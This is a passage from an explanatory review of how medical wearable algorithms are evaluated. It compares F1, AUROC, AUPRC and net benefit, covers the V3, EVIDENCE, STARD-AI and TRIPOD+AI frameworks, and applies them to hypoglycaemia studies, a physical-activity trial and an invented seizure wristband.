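In the second row, the model predicts a 2% risk for someone whose true risk is 20%, so they go untreated even though their true risk is above the 10% treatment threshold. F1 rises because the model produces fewer false positives. Net benefit falls because, at this threshold, a missed case counts as much as nine false positives. AUROC does not change. It is proper only in a weak sense, meaning that a wrong model can score as well as the correct one but not better.

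The same thing happened with real patients when the team corrected ADNEX's underestimated risks. At the 10% threshold, F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76 and accuracy from 79% to 69%. More women crossed the threshold, and the published rates imply that the corrected model flagged 13 more malignant tumours and about 105 more benign ones. A 10% threshold treats flagging one more malignant tumour as worth flagging up to nine more benign ones, so the correction was slightly beneficial. Net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444, but a developer who relied on F1 would have rejected the correction.

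This objection is weaker when the developer can choose the threshold. Any two models that rank people identically have the same best value of each measure across all thresholds, so distortions like these no longer improve it. F1 is misleading in the simulation because the threshold came from a clinical decision that F1 does not account for.

### What F1 assumes about false alarms

Suppose two detectors monitor the same patients, who have 100 events in total. Detector A has a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 50%. Detector B has a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 90%. The last three rows show the number of detections minus the harm from false alarms, with the harm of one false alarm measured as a fraction of the benefit of one detection.

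| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 90 | 60 |
| Events missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 6.7 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Value if a false alarm costs 0.05 | 85.5 | 59.7 |
| Value if a false alarm costs 0.36 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Value if a false alarm costs 0.50 | 45.0 | 56.7 |

Detector A finds 30 more events than detector B and raises 83.3 more false alarms, so the two have equal net benefit when the harm of a false alarm is 30 / 83.3 = 0.36 of the benefit of a detection. If the harm is smaller than that, A is the better choice despite its lower F1. For a convulsive seizure at night, when a false alarm wakes a relative and a missed seizure could be fatal, the relative harm is far below 0.36 and A is clearly better. If each alarm sent an ambulance, B might be better.

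F1 weights precision and sensitivity equally, but how many extra detections offset a false alarm depends on how good the detector already is. In terms of counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For a fixed number of events, a small increase in false alarms leaves F1 unchanged if each extra false alarm comes with F1 / (2 − F1) extra detections. This ratio is 0.47 at detector A's score, 0.56 at detector B's, and only 0.19 at 0.32, the winning score in the 2025 seizure challenge. A false alarm disturbs the patient just as much in all three cases.

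A weighted version, F-beta, lets the researcher favour sensitivity. With beta set to 2, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.64, which reverses the ranking. Van Calster and colleagues extend their objections to F-beta, and choosing beta is an obscure way of stating how much a missed case matters relative to a false alarm. They also point out that F1 changes if the positive and negative labels are swapped. In the opening example of 8,640 windows, the detector had an F1 of 0.53 for finding the condition, but its F1 for finding normal windows would be 0.99.

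The Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers prefer to F1, does not change when the positive and negative labels are swapped. However, it requires a count of true negatives, and *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that it can become unstable when positives are extremely rare. The same paper describes F1 as well suited to rare positives because it ignores true negatives.

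### Probabilities for people and marks on a timeline

The two sides are mostly giving advice about different outputs.

| | A probability for each person | Marks on a timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The chance that a patient has AF | The start and end of each seizure |
| True negatives | People without the condition | No natural count |
| Who sets the threshold | Doctor and patient, for each decision | Usually the manufacturer, before sale |
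| Measures that fit | AUROC, calibration plot, net benefit | Event sensitivity, precision, false alarms per day |

Van Calster and colleagues state that they make no claims about tasks without well-defined true negatives, such as detecting lesions in images. Detecting seizures in a recording is also such a task, so citing their review as proof that a seizure benchmark should not use F1 applies it outside its stated scope.

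For a diagnosis or a prognosis, their case is very strong. Avoiding surgery is a real benefit for a patient without the disease, and such patients are easy to count. The doctor sees the probability and can combine it with the patient's wishes, but this works only if the probability is right. A study that reported only F1 at one threshold would not help a doctor who preferred a different threshold.

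The case for F1 is strongest in a benchmark of event detectors. Some detectors output only start and end times, so there is no probability to calibrate. The organisers do not know whether the winner will be used in a bedside alarm or in software for reviewing recordings, so they cannot say how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm. They still need a ranking, and F1 at least prevents a detector from winning by flagging everything or almost nothing. Unlike AUROC, it can be calculated without counting true negatives.

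Someone who buys a seizure alarm with a fixed threshold never sees a probability, so its calibration is of little direct use to them. They need to know how many seizures the device detects and how often it will disturb them. The manufacturer could still use calibration to offer a more sensitive setting to people who live alone.

Net benefit can cross the boundary with a small change. Its formula needs hits, false alarms and a cost, and the number of people only sets the scale. On a timeline, days can take the place of people:

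value per day = detections per day − cost of a false alarm × false alarms per day

In the 2025 seizure challenge, HySEIZa found 60% of seizures and SeizureTransformer found 37%. At about 2.2 seizures a day, HySEIZa would detect roughly 0.5 more seizures and raise about 11.7 more false alarms each day than SeizureTransformer. HySEIZa is the better choice only if missing a seizure is at least 23 times as bad as a false alarm. This figure is rough because the published sensitivities are averages over patients, but it gives a clinic something concrete to discuss, unlike a difference in F1. The calculation also assumes that all false alarms are equally bad, but the tenth in one night may well lead someone to switch the device off.

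### An hour's warning of low blood sugar

Some systems fit partly in both columns because they give a probability for each fixed period, such as an hour. Every hour without an event is then a true negative, and the STRATOS measures apply, but a patient experiences the output as a series of alarms.

Aziz and colleagues describe one such system in their review of early disease detection. Alkhateeb, AlSaad and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting*. Their study followed 33 adults in Qatar with type 1 diabetes, who risk low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia) when they fast. Participants wore a glucose sensor and a wristband, and a neural network used the previous 36 hours of data to predict whether glucose would fall to 70 mg/dL or below in the next hour.

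The test data covered 3,638 hours from people who were not in the training data, and 133 of those hours (3.7%) had a low reading. The network's AUROC was 0.867, which sounds good. At the chosen threshold it identified 77% of the hours with a low reading, but its precision was only 0.14. It raised 718 alerts, or 4.7 a day, of which 4.1 were false. The specificity was 82%, which would not have looked alarming either, because the roughly 616 false alerts fell within 3,505 hours without a low reading.

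About 102 of those alerts were right, so the system beats having no alerts only if the burden of a false alert is less than 102 / 616, or about a sixth, of the benefit of a true one. That is plausible if the wearer responds by checking a glucose reading, but less so if they break a fast each time. The benefit may also be smaller than it appears, since an hour can count as positive even when glucose was already low in the hour before.

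Alkhateeb and colleagues attribute the low precision to the rarity of events. That is only part of the explanation, because another of their networks had a precision of 0.54 on the same test set, with a sensitivity of 41%. This network also has the better F1, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. It would raise about 569 fewer false alerts than the more sensitive network but miss about 47 more low hours, so the more sensitive network is preferable if missing a low hour is more than about 12 times as harmful as a false alert. Alkhateeb and colleagues say that a missed low is worse than a false alarm and that they set thresholds on clinical grounds, but according to their methods section, they chose thresholds by maximising F1.

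The study also shows why calibration needs checking for each model. Aziz and colleagues cite a Brier score of about 0.03 to support the calibration of the network with an AUROC of 0.867, but that score belongs to a different network in the study. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The network with the AUROC of 0.867 raised an alert whenever its predicted risk reached 40%. If its probabilities had been right, at least 40% of the alerts would have been true, but only 14% were. At that threshold, t / (1 − t) is 0.67, which gives a net benefit of −0.08, worse than never alerting anyone.

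A Brier score of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast that gave every hour the same 3.7% risk would score 0.035. The better-calibrated network scored 0.027 on the test data, an improvement of about 23%. Several other networks scored between 0.049 and 0.100, so their probabilities were further from the actual outcomes than the constant forecast was.

An earlier study had much higher scores and a similar gap between measures. Fleischer, Hansen and Cichosz (2022), in *Hypoglycemia event prediction from CGM using ensemble learning*, used 3.7 million glucose readings from 225 patients to predict lows within 40 minutes. The AUROC was 0.988, but when scored by event, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 90%, an average warning of 17.5 minutes and a "false-positive rate" of 38%. Events have no count of true negatives, so the 38% is probably the share of alarms that were false,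 which few readers would have expected from an AUROC of nearly 1.

### Precision-recall curves

In such cases, many machine-learning researchers replace AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual argument that the ROC curve can look deceptively good when negatives are very common. In the hypoglycaemia study, false alerts occurred in 18% of the hours without a low reading but accounted for 86% of all alerts.

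The precision-recall curve can also distinguish models with similar AUROCs. Alkhateeb and colleagues found that adding wristband data raised AUPRC from 0.31–0.35 to as much as 0.52, while AUROC changed little. Aziz and colleagues consider AUPRC especially informative when the classes are very unequal in size.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that AUPRC is generally the better measure for rare conditions. They show mathematically that this is not so, and that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. In a seizure study, for instance, AUPRC could rise because results improved for patients with frequent seizures, even if they did not improve for patients with few. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of the claim, and found that authors often made it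 without a citation or cited papers that do not argue it.

Van Calster and colleagues agree, and add that AUROC does not overestimate anything, because it measures ranking and was not designed to measure the burden of false alarms. No value of AUROC shows that a model is useful, however common the condition is. AUPRC mixes ranking with prevalence, so its value is hard to interpret. When Alkhateeb and colleagues tested their networks on equal numbers of low and normal hours, AUPRC rose above 0.86, although the main network's AUROC stayed about the same. Guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.037 on the natural data and 0.5 on the balanced data. An AUPRC therefore means little without the prevalence, and comparing values from different datasets is unreliable.

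A clear advantage of the precision-recall curve for event detectors is that it needs no true negatives. A plot of sensitivity against false alarms per day does not need them either. It also depends less on how often events occur, and clinicians can read the false-alarm burden directly from the axis. Researchers in medical imaging have long used a similar plot, the free-response ROC curve, which uses false positives per image instead.

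### Metrics Reloaded

Imaging researchers have faced the same choice between measures. Metrics Reloaded, guidance published in 2024, recommends that they describe their problem before choosing metrics, rather than work from a single list. They first decide whether the task is to classify a whole image, find objects in it or outline structures pixel by pixel. The choice of metrics then depends on that answer and on other features of the problem, such as how rare the target is and how serious the errors are.

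The imaging categories carry over to wearables fairly well. Diagnosing a person resembles classifying a whole image, detecting a seizure resembles detecting an object, and labeling time windows resembles labeling pixels. On this view, AUROC for a diagnosis and F1 for events can both be right. The two sets of guidance are also connected. Gary Collins, second author of the STRATOS review, also worked on the imaging project, and the review cites Metrics Reloaded where it excludes lesion detection from its scope.

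Three members of the imaging project, Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), revisited the guidance in an editorial, *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*. The review *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI* (2025) covered a wider range of tasks, including regression and survival analysis, as well as measures of calibration. Regression is the closest match to endpoints such as minutes of sleep, for which neither F1 nor AUROC is suitable. Still images have no equivalent of detection delay, so a researcher who uses the imaging scheme to evaluate an alarm has to add delay as a measure.

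## The EVIDENCE checklist and the validation of sensor-based measures

Choosing the right metric is only part of validating a device. A clinician or trial sponsor also needs to know whether the sensor records its signal correctly and whether the final measure is meaningful for their patients. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) sorted this evidence into three stages in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*. Several of them work for the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), which also produced the EVIDENCE reporting checklist and much of the later guidance. Most assessments of these tools therefore come from people who helped to make them.

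### Where window-level accuracy fits in V3

| Stage | What it tests | Example: walking speed from a wearable |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the sensor records the physical signal correctly, on a test bench | Does the accelerometer give the right readings on a shaking table? |
| Analytical validation | Whether the algorithm turns the signal into a correct measure, in people | Does the calculated speed match a timing system? |
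| Clinical validation | Whether the measure is meaningful for a stated group of patients and a stated use | Does walking speed predict dementia in older adults? |

Window-level accuracy is part of analytical validation because it compares an algorithm's output with a reference standard in people. It does not complete that stage unless the window label is the device's only output. Goldsack and colleagues expect a direct comparison with a reference standard for every output of the algorithm. A sleep tracker that displays minutes awake therefore needs a test of that total as well as of its epoch labels.

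The term "sample-level" can mislead because it has different meanings in V3 and machine learning. In V3, "sample-level data" means the sensor's output, such as 50 acceleration readings a second, which engineers check during verification. In machine-learning papers, "sample-level accuracy" usually means the proportion of windows labelled correctly, which provides no evidence that the sensor has been verified.

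V3 does not specify which metric to use, because Goldsack and colleagues leave statistical methods outside its scope. They also reject a single threshold for all devices. Where a clear reference standard exists, they advise researchers to set a threshold in advance, based on how accurate the reference is and how much accuracy the clinical use requires.

### Why passing one stage does not guarantee the next

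A step counter can be inaccurate even when its accelerometer is accurate, and it can work in one group but fail in another. Goldsack and colleagues give the example of an algorithm developed on healthy college athletes, which would probably miscount the steps of someone with nerve damage or a walking disorder. The algorithm would need a new analytical validation in those patients, but the sensor would not need another bench test.

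An accurate measure can still be clinically uninformative. In den Brinker and colleagues' study, some patients with COPD did not cough more when their disease got worse, so even a perfect cough count would not have warned of their flare-ups.

An algorithm can also pass clinical validation for the wrong reason. Clinical validation often compares people with a condition to people without it, and a network trained on the DeepBeat data, for example, might separate the two groups by detecting exercise tests.

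Software updates can make earlier evidence obsolete. If the algorithm changes, researchers need to repeat the analytical validation, although they can use stored sensor data if the hardware is the same. Revalidation is harder when different companies supply the parts. *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* (Coravos, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a change in early signal processing can alter the input to every later algorithm.

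Goldsack and colleagues also warn against testing a new version only against the previous one. Suppose each version counts 5% fewer steps than the one before. After three updates, the device would count 14% fewer steps than the original (0.95³ = 0.857), although each update was within 5% of the version it was tested against.

In 2024 DiMe extended the framework to V3+, which adds usability validation, a test of whether people can use the device easily and as intended. Usability affects the data as well as the user's comfort. *Unleashing the full potential of digital outcome measures in clinical trials* (Tackney, Carpenter and Villar, 2024) notes that people comply better with more comfortable devices, which makes the recordings more complete.

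### What the EVIDENCE checklist asks for

V3 describes the tests a device needs, and EVIDENCE lists what a paper about those tests should report. DiMe's *EValuatIng connecteD sENsor teChnologiEs (EVIDENCE) Checklist* (2021) names the 12 experts who wrote it. They developed its 25 items in a virtual workshop and later rounds of feedback, according to the launch slides, DiMe's *EVIDENCE publication checklist for studies evaluating connected sensor technologies* (2021). They modelled it on checklists including CONSORT, for randomised trials, and STARD, for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

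EVIDENCE applies to studies whose main aim is to evaluate a digital measurement product, from proof of concept through the three V3 stages to usability. It does not cover electronic questionnaires, apps that deliver treatment, smart pill boxes, or studies of data security. Its sensor-specific items include make and model, position on the body, algorithm, software version, wear time and reference standard.

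The Digital Sensing Workshop (2023), held at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted the checklist for mental health research. The adaptation, EVIDENCE-MH, has these items among others:

| Topic | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Measure | The targets and outcomes measured |
| Reference standard | The standard with which they compare the device |
| Software version | The version number and manufacturer, where possible |
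| Statistics | All statistical analyses, and all machine-learning methods and model assumptions |
| Missing data | Missing data of every type, and how they handled them |
| Wear time (preferred, not required) | The minimum wear time for a meaningful dataset |

*Advancing digital sensing in mental health research* presents EVIDENCE-MH as one remedy for findings that other researchers cannot reproduce, a problem it attributes partly to unstandardised reporting. The checklist's items should help make reports more consistent.

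But no item in EVIDENCE-MH, or in DiMe's list of sensor-specific items, requires authors to justify their metric or their unit of analysis. The original list includes a "selection rationale", but this concerns the choice of sensor. The hypothetical cough monitor was 98.9% accurate over one-second windows but displayed 1,304 coughs instead of 500. A paper on it could fully describe the sensor, algorithm, reference standard and statistics, report only the 98.9%, and still satisfy these items.

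EVIDENCE-MH comes closest to addressing the unit of analysis in its item on sample size, which allows authors to report the number of measurements instead of the number of participants in a study of a single person. This is reasonable when the conclusion concerns only that person.

A checklist like EVIDENCE shows whether a paper reports a choice, while risk-of-bias tools address whether the choice was sound. *The WEAR-BOT checklist* is a risk-of-bias tool for wearables. It has separate versions for validity and reliability studies, and its questions cover both study design and statistical analysis.

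### Reporting in 303 validation studies

*A systematic review assessing the state of analytical validation* (Sharma, Djambazova and colleagues, 2023) checked 303 papers from April 2020 to April 2023 against the 13 EVIDENCE items most relevant to analytical validation. It rated the reporting in 208 papers (69%) as high quality. Two of the reviewers, Jessie Bakker and Jennifer Goldsack, had helped write the checklist.

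The 69% figure does not account for two items that many papers left out. Race or ethnicity was missing from 91% of papers, and the software version from 58.4%. Only about 126 papers gave a version, so at most 42% could have met the standard if Sharma and colleagues had required one. They note that some devices have no separate software, so a missing version is not always an omission. A further 17.8% of papers did not describe the algorithm.

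The selection of papers also favoured high scores. Sharma and colleagues included only studies with a reference standard, a described outcome and a statistical approach, so every paper passed those three items automatically. At the full-text stage, they excluded 66 of 380 papers on digital devices for lacking a suitable reference standard. They mostly recorded whether information was present, so a paper that reported only window accuracy could score the same for its statistics as one that tested the clinical endpoint.

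The review also does not show whether the checklist improved reporting. DiMe published EVIDENCE in May 2021, 13 months into the review period, but Sharma and colleagues did not compare papers from before and after. The launch slides cite an earlier review in which 73% of studies named the software used in the analysis, but naming software is easier than giving its version, so that figure is not comparable with the later review's figure for software versions.

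The review also found that 142 of the 303 studies (47%) did not select participants for having a disease. Their results may be sound for healthy users, but a doctor would need further evidence before relying on the same device for patients.

### Choosing a reference standard

The quality of a reference standard limits the quality of any comparison with it. Bakker, McClenahan and colleagues (2025) rank reference measures in *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* and advise researchers to use the highest-ranked one available.

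| Rank | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defining: the recording on which the medical definition depends | Polysomnography for sleep stages |
| 2 | Principal: another objective recording that experts can re-examine | An automatic arm cuff for blood pressure |
| 3 | Manual: a trained professional's observation | Counting breaths by watching the chest |
| 4 | Reported: a record by the patient or a carer, using a tested diary | A sleep diary for time in bed |
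| 5 | New manual comparator | Annotating night-time video for scratching |
| 6 | New reported comparator | A new diary of daily activities |
| 7 | Anchors: several related measures in different units | A doctor's tremor score and a patient questionnaire |

Before choosing a reference, researchers define the measure and its units, the patients, the setting and the intended use. Unless the reference is an anchor, it must be in the same units as the device's output or in units that researchers can convert. This requirement helps with the mismatch between windows and endpoints. If the measure is minutes awake per night, researchers need a reference value in minutes awake, and epoch labels alone are not enough, but if the measure is a sleep or wake label, epoch accuracy meets the requirement.

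Bakker and colleagues accept two reasons for choosing a lower-ranked reference. A higher-ranked one may be too risky, as when measuring blood pressure would require a catheter in an artery. It may also be unsuitable for the patients, as automatic cuffs may be for people with arrhythmias. Cost and convenience are rarely sufficient reasons.

The best reference may also be available only in a laboratory, while patients will use the device at home. Bakker and colleagues advise researchers to work out why performance might differ at home. If heat or humidity could affect the sensor, the device needs more verification. If people might wear it incorrectly, it needs usability testing. If being at home changes the relationship between the signal and the measure, researchers should keep the laboratory test and add a second one at home with a lower-ranked reference.

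When no reference exists, researchers should try to create one before the validation study starts. For night-time scratching in people with eczema, for example, an existing questionnaire gives a score from 0 to 28, which is not directly comparable with scratches per hour, so researchers have had trained observers annotate video instead. If other teams adopt the same scoring rules and their observers agree well, video annotation could become an established manual reference.

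If even that is impossible, researchers can check whether the device's measure is associated with several anchors. Bakker and colleagues do not count this as analytical validation, because error cannot be measured directly when the units differ. With several anchors, researchers are also less tempted to tune an algorithm until it reproduces the flaws of one rating scale.

DiMe's *Statistical methodology considerations for analytical validation studies* (2024) recommends confirmatory factor analysis for comparisons with questionnaires. The model treats each day's digital reading as a noisy sign of one underlying trait and each questionnaire item as a noisy sign of another. It then estimates how strongly the two traits are related. Ordinary correlations understate this relationship, because

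observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If two measures have an underlying correlation of 0.8 and each has a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation would be only 0.56. Correcting for measurement noise is useful, but the result is still a correlation, so it does not measure agreement.

The hierarchy also ranks methods rather than measured errors. Polysomnography is at the top even though technicians disagree when they score it, and annotated video of scratching is only fifth, although several observers can review the same recording. Researchers therefore need to report how well their annotators agreed. Bakker and colleagues name the choice of statistical technique as a key remaining gap, so neither V3 nor the hierarchy specifies which metric to report.

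### Eight questions for clinical trials

A validated measure can still give a misleading trial result, depending on how researchers collect and summarise it. Tackney and colleagues set out eight questions for investigators. They illustrate the second, third and fourth with stride velocity 95th centile (SV95C), a measure for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of childhood. SV95C is the speed that only the fastest 5% of a child's strides exceed, as recorded by an ankle sensor.

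| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. How finely should the outcome divide time? | By minute, day or week |
| 2. How long should measurement last? | 180 hours, to even out weekdays and weekends |
| 3. Which summary is best? | The 95th centile of stride speed or the median |
| 4. What counts as missing data, and what should happen to it? | Leaving out children with under 50 hours of recording |
| 5. Can the detailed data reveal more about the treatment? | The time of day when activity changes |
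| 6. Exactly which treatment effect should the trial estimate? | How to handle a software update during the trial |
| 7. How do seasons and behaviour affect the design? | People moving more in summer |
| 8. Will other researchers be able to combine the results? | 266 different digital outcomes in 21 diabetes trials |

SV95C shows how evidence about a sensor can complement evidence about the endpoint. In a motion-capture laboratory, the sensor detected 98.7% of strides. The missed strides have little effect on the endpoint, because even if they were all among the fastest, the reported value would be the true 93.8th centile (0.95 × 98.7) instead of the 95th. SV95C values from two 15-day recordings of the same children agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Median SV95C was 1.58 metres a second in children with the disease and 2.71 in healthy children of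 the same age.

The European Medicines Agency accepted SV95C as a secondary outcome in 2019 and as a primary outcome in 2023. Tackney and colleagues caution against copying its design for other diseases. It is unclear, for example, why its developers compared only the 50th and 95th centiles. They chose SV95C largely because it was the most sensitive to decline, but that does not show whether other centiles would have done better.

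The US FDA has issued final guidance on collecting trial data remotely with digital health technologies. The technologies may be regulated medical devices, low-risk consumer products or tools built for research, and Bakker and colleagues apply the same principles of analytical validation to all of them. A measure that supports a claim of efficacy in a late-stage trial also needs a regulator's endorsement. The FDA can assess it as a biomarker, such as heart rate, or as a measure of how patients feel or function. The FDA can also accept a measure for a single trial, but this acceptance is narrower than the qualification it gave Apple's AFib History.

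The company Bellerophon obtained such an agreement for a trial of inhaled nitric oxide in people with scarring and high blood pressure in the lungs. The outcome was daily minutes of moderate-to-vigorous physical activity, measured by a wrist sensor. In an earlier trial of 44 people, the treated group did better than the placebo group by 12.3 minutes a day. With the digital outcome, the company could plan for 140 participants instead of the 300 it would have needed with a questionnaire. The larger trial found no benefit and stopped early.

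The drug may not work, so this failure does not prove that the measure was poor. But the company had selected the outcome from several in a small trial. Of the five that Tackney and colleagues list, the other four showed no statistically significant difference. If the drug had no effect and the five outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 23%. The outcomes are related, so the true chance would be lower. Choosing the best of several models on the same data carries the same risk.

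In the small trial, a week of recording before treatment was not enough for a baseline, so the investigators used the first month after randomisation instead. If the drug had begun to work during that month, the baseline would have included part of its effect.

### Simulating the physical activity trial

Tackney and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials, modelled on Bellerophon's smaller trial, to see how such choices alter the result. Each simulated trial had 44 participants, two on treatment for each one on placebo. Baseline activity averaged 77 minutes a day, the true benefit was 12.5 minutes, and each person's activity varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 46 minutes. The analysis compared average activity over the follow-up period, adjusting for baseline.

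With these settings, shortening the follow-up from four weeks to two would increase the standard error from about 2.9 to 4.0 minutes and cut the chance of detecting the benefit from about 99% to 87%. But the simulation assumes that days are independent and that, apart from day-to-day noise, people's changes from baseline differ very little, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If that standard deviation were 20 minutes, the standard error would be 7.1 minutes with four weeks of follow-up and 7.6 with two. Longer recording would then help much less, and the trial would need more people.

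Seasonal changes made the estimate less precise but did not bias it as long as the treatment worked equally well all year, because randomisation spread the seasons across both groups. Tackney and colleagues also simulated a treatment that worked slightly better in summer. In their most extreme case, half of the participants moved from winter to summer during the trial, which added 10 minutes to their daily activity, plus 1 more minute if they were on treatment. The average estimate would then be 13.0 minutes instead of 12.5, a small error.

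People may also be more active at first because they know that someone is monitoring them (the "observer effect"). If this added 1 minute a day to the treated group in the first week only, it would raise the estimated benefit by 0.25 minutes a day over four weeks and 0.5 over two. Investigators could discard the first days of recording, but they would lose data.

Missing data caused more serious problems. When days were missing at random, the estimate stayed unbiased but became less precise. When the least active days were missing, the simulated trials overestimated the benefit and the standard error rose sharply. This second pattern is plausible because people may take a sensor off when they feel ill.

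Requiring a minimum amount of data would not necessarily prevent this. The Bellerophon trial accepted a month of recording if the patient wore the sensor for 10 waking hours on at least 14 days. Suppose a patient is active for 100 minutes on each of 14 good days and 40 minutes on each of 14 bad days, but takes the sensor off on the bad days. The recording would count as complete and show a daily average of 100 minutes instead of 70.

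The direction of the error also depends on who stops wearing the device. Suppose everyone in the placebo group behaved like this patient, while the treated group improved by 12.5 minutes a day and wore the sensor every day. The treated group would average 82.5 minutes and the placebo group 100. A helpful drug would then appear to reduce activity by 17.5 minutes a day, even if the algorithm labelled every recorded minute correctly.

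## STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI applied to a wearable study

EVIDENCE covers sensor studies in general. A paper about an algorithm that detects or predicts disease may also fall under STARD-AI or TRIPOD+AI, two newer reporting guidelines for medical AI. Neither prevents authors from reporting only window-level scores, though some of their items make this easier to notice.

### Disclosure and judgement

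STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI, like EVIDENCE, list what authors should disclose. They do not tell researchers how to design or analyse a study, and following them does not make the methods sound. Testing a model on its own training data, for example, is still a poor test when authors report it openly. Collins (2025), the statistician who led TRIPOD+AI, describes such guidelines as reminders and recommendations, not requirements, in the slides *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*.

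Assessors can judge the choice with a risk-of-bias tool. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides one for prediction models, with 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how researchers tested it. The questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. An assessor rates each of these four areas as low, high or unclear risk. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review that used the tool, rated the whole evaluation as high-risk if any one area was high-risk. The assessor also rates applicability, which is whether the study fits the intended use.

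Assessors still depend on good reporting. If a paper does not explain how the researchers divided the data, assessors cannot tell whether windows from the same person appear in both the training and test sets.

### Which guideline applies

STARD-AI is for studies that compare an AI-based diagnostic test with a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 40 items, compared with 30 in STARD 2015, which covers all diagnostic tests. Sounderajah and colleagues count 18 of the 40 as new or modified. The additions cover where the data came from, who annotated them, which devices recorded them and how researchers processed them, as well as algorithmic bias, tests on outside data, and access to data and code.

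The team first reviewed the literature, surveyed experts and consulted patients and the public. More than 240 people then took part in a Delphi process, in which participants rate draft items over several rounds and see the results of earlier rounds. After a consensus meeting, a steering committee settled the final list.

TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or test models for predicting a person's outcome, usually as a probability. The outcome can be a condition the person already has or one that may develop later. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items, divided into 52 sub-items. The guideline replaces the 2015 version of TRIPOD and applies to ordinary regression as well as machine learning. It came from a Delphi process with 170 respondents in the first round and 200 in the second.

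A study of whether a watch's alerts match AF on an ECG falls under STARD-AI, and a model that forecasts low blood sugar an hour ahead falls under TRIPOD+AI. The two guidelines overlap when a paper develops a diagnostic model and tests its accuracy. STARD-AI fits a sleep tracker that reports minutes awake poorly, because minutes awake are not a condition that a person either has or lacks.

Two other guidelines cover later stages of research. DECIDE-AI is for early, small-scale studies of AI decision support in clinical use. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials of treatments or services that include AI.

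### An invented seizure detector

Suppose researchers test a wristband meant to alert carers to convulsive seizures at home. Forty people with epilepsy wear it for three days each in a hospital unit, which gives 2,880 hours of monitoring. Video-EEG is the reference standard. The software divides the recordings into ten-second windows, discards those with heavy movement as unreliable, and labels the remaining 720,000 windows, which cover 2,000 hours.

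The paper reports an accuracy of 99.8% and a specificity of 99.8%. It does not report these results:

- The patients had 36 seizures, each lasting a minute. Six of them fell in the discarded time, because convulsions involve heavy movement.
- The wristband detected 18 of the other 30 seizures, so it caught half of the full 36.
- It raised 480 false alarms, or 5.8 per 24 hours of scored recording. Only 18 of its 498 alarms (3.6%) were real.

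A wristband that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 99.98%.

### The study under STARD-AI

The table shows how the authors could satisfy the most relevant items without changing their analysis. The quotations come from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

| Item | What the authors could write | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
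| 1. "at least one measure of accuracy within title or abstract" | Accuracy was 99.8% | Nothing about missed seizures |
| 7. Eligibility criteria "at both participant level and data level" | We excluded windows with heavy movement | Some recording time is missing, but not how much |
| 18. "Methods for estimating or comparing measures of diagnostic accuracy" | We calculated accuracy and specificity over all scored windows | The unit of analysis, but not the reason for it |
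| 22. "Intended sample size and how it was determined" | We wanted 500,000 windows for a narrow confidence interval | The authors treated windows as independent |
| 28. Whether the data match the expected "distribution of the target condition" | No, seizures are more frequent in this unit than at home | Precision will probably be even lower at home |
| 30. "Cross tabulation of the index test results" against the reference standard | 108 true positives, 72 false negatives, 1,440 false positives, 718,380 true negatives | Window sensitivity is 60% and precision is 7% |
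| 31. "Estimates of diagnostic accuracy and their precision" | Specificity was 99.8% (99.79 to 99.81%) | A misleadingly narrow range |

Item 30 exposes the fault most clearly. Although the study does not report sensitivity, anyone can calculate it from the four counts. But those are counts of windows, so, as in the opening example, they cannot show how many seizures the wristband missed or how many separate false alarms it raised.

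A study can easily satisfy the other items without correcting the fault. Item 28 requires only a statement of whether the data are representative, so a study can meet it by reporting that they are not. Item 23 covers error analysis, which might have revealed the six discarded seizures, but it applies only if the authors analysed their errors.

### The study under TRIPOD+AI

Suppose that the wristband's software gives each window a probability of seizure and that the authors follow TRIPOD+AI instead.

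| Item | What the authors could write | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| 8a. Define the outcome and give "the rationale for choosing this outcome" | A seizure in a ten-second window, the usual unit in this field | The unit of analysis and a weak reason for it |
| 10. "justify that the study size was sufficient to answer the research question" | We had 720,000 windows | The authors counted windows instead of people or seizures |
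| 11. "Provide reasons for omitting any data" | Heavy movement spoils the signal | Why time is missing, but not that it contained seizures |
| 12e. "Specify all measures and plots used (and their rationale)" | Accuracy and specificity, to allow comparison with earlier studies | A weak reason for the choice of measures |
| 20b. "number of outcome events, follow-up time, and amount of missing data" | 180 positive windows, 2,880 hours, 31% missing | How much time the scores cover |
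| 23a. "Report model performance estimates with confidence intervals" | The same figures as under STARD-AI | The same misleadingly narrow range |

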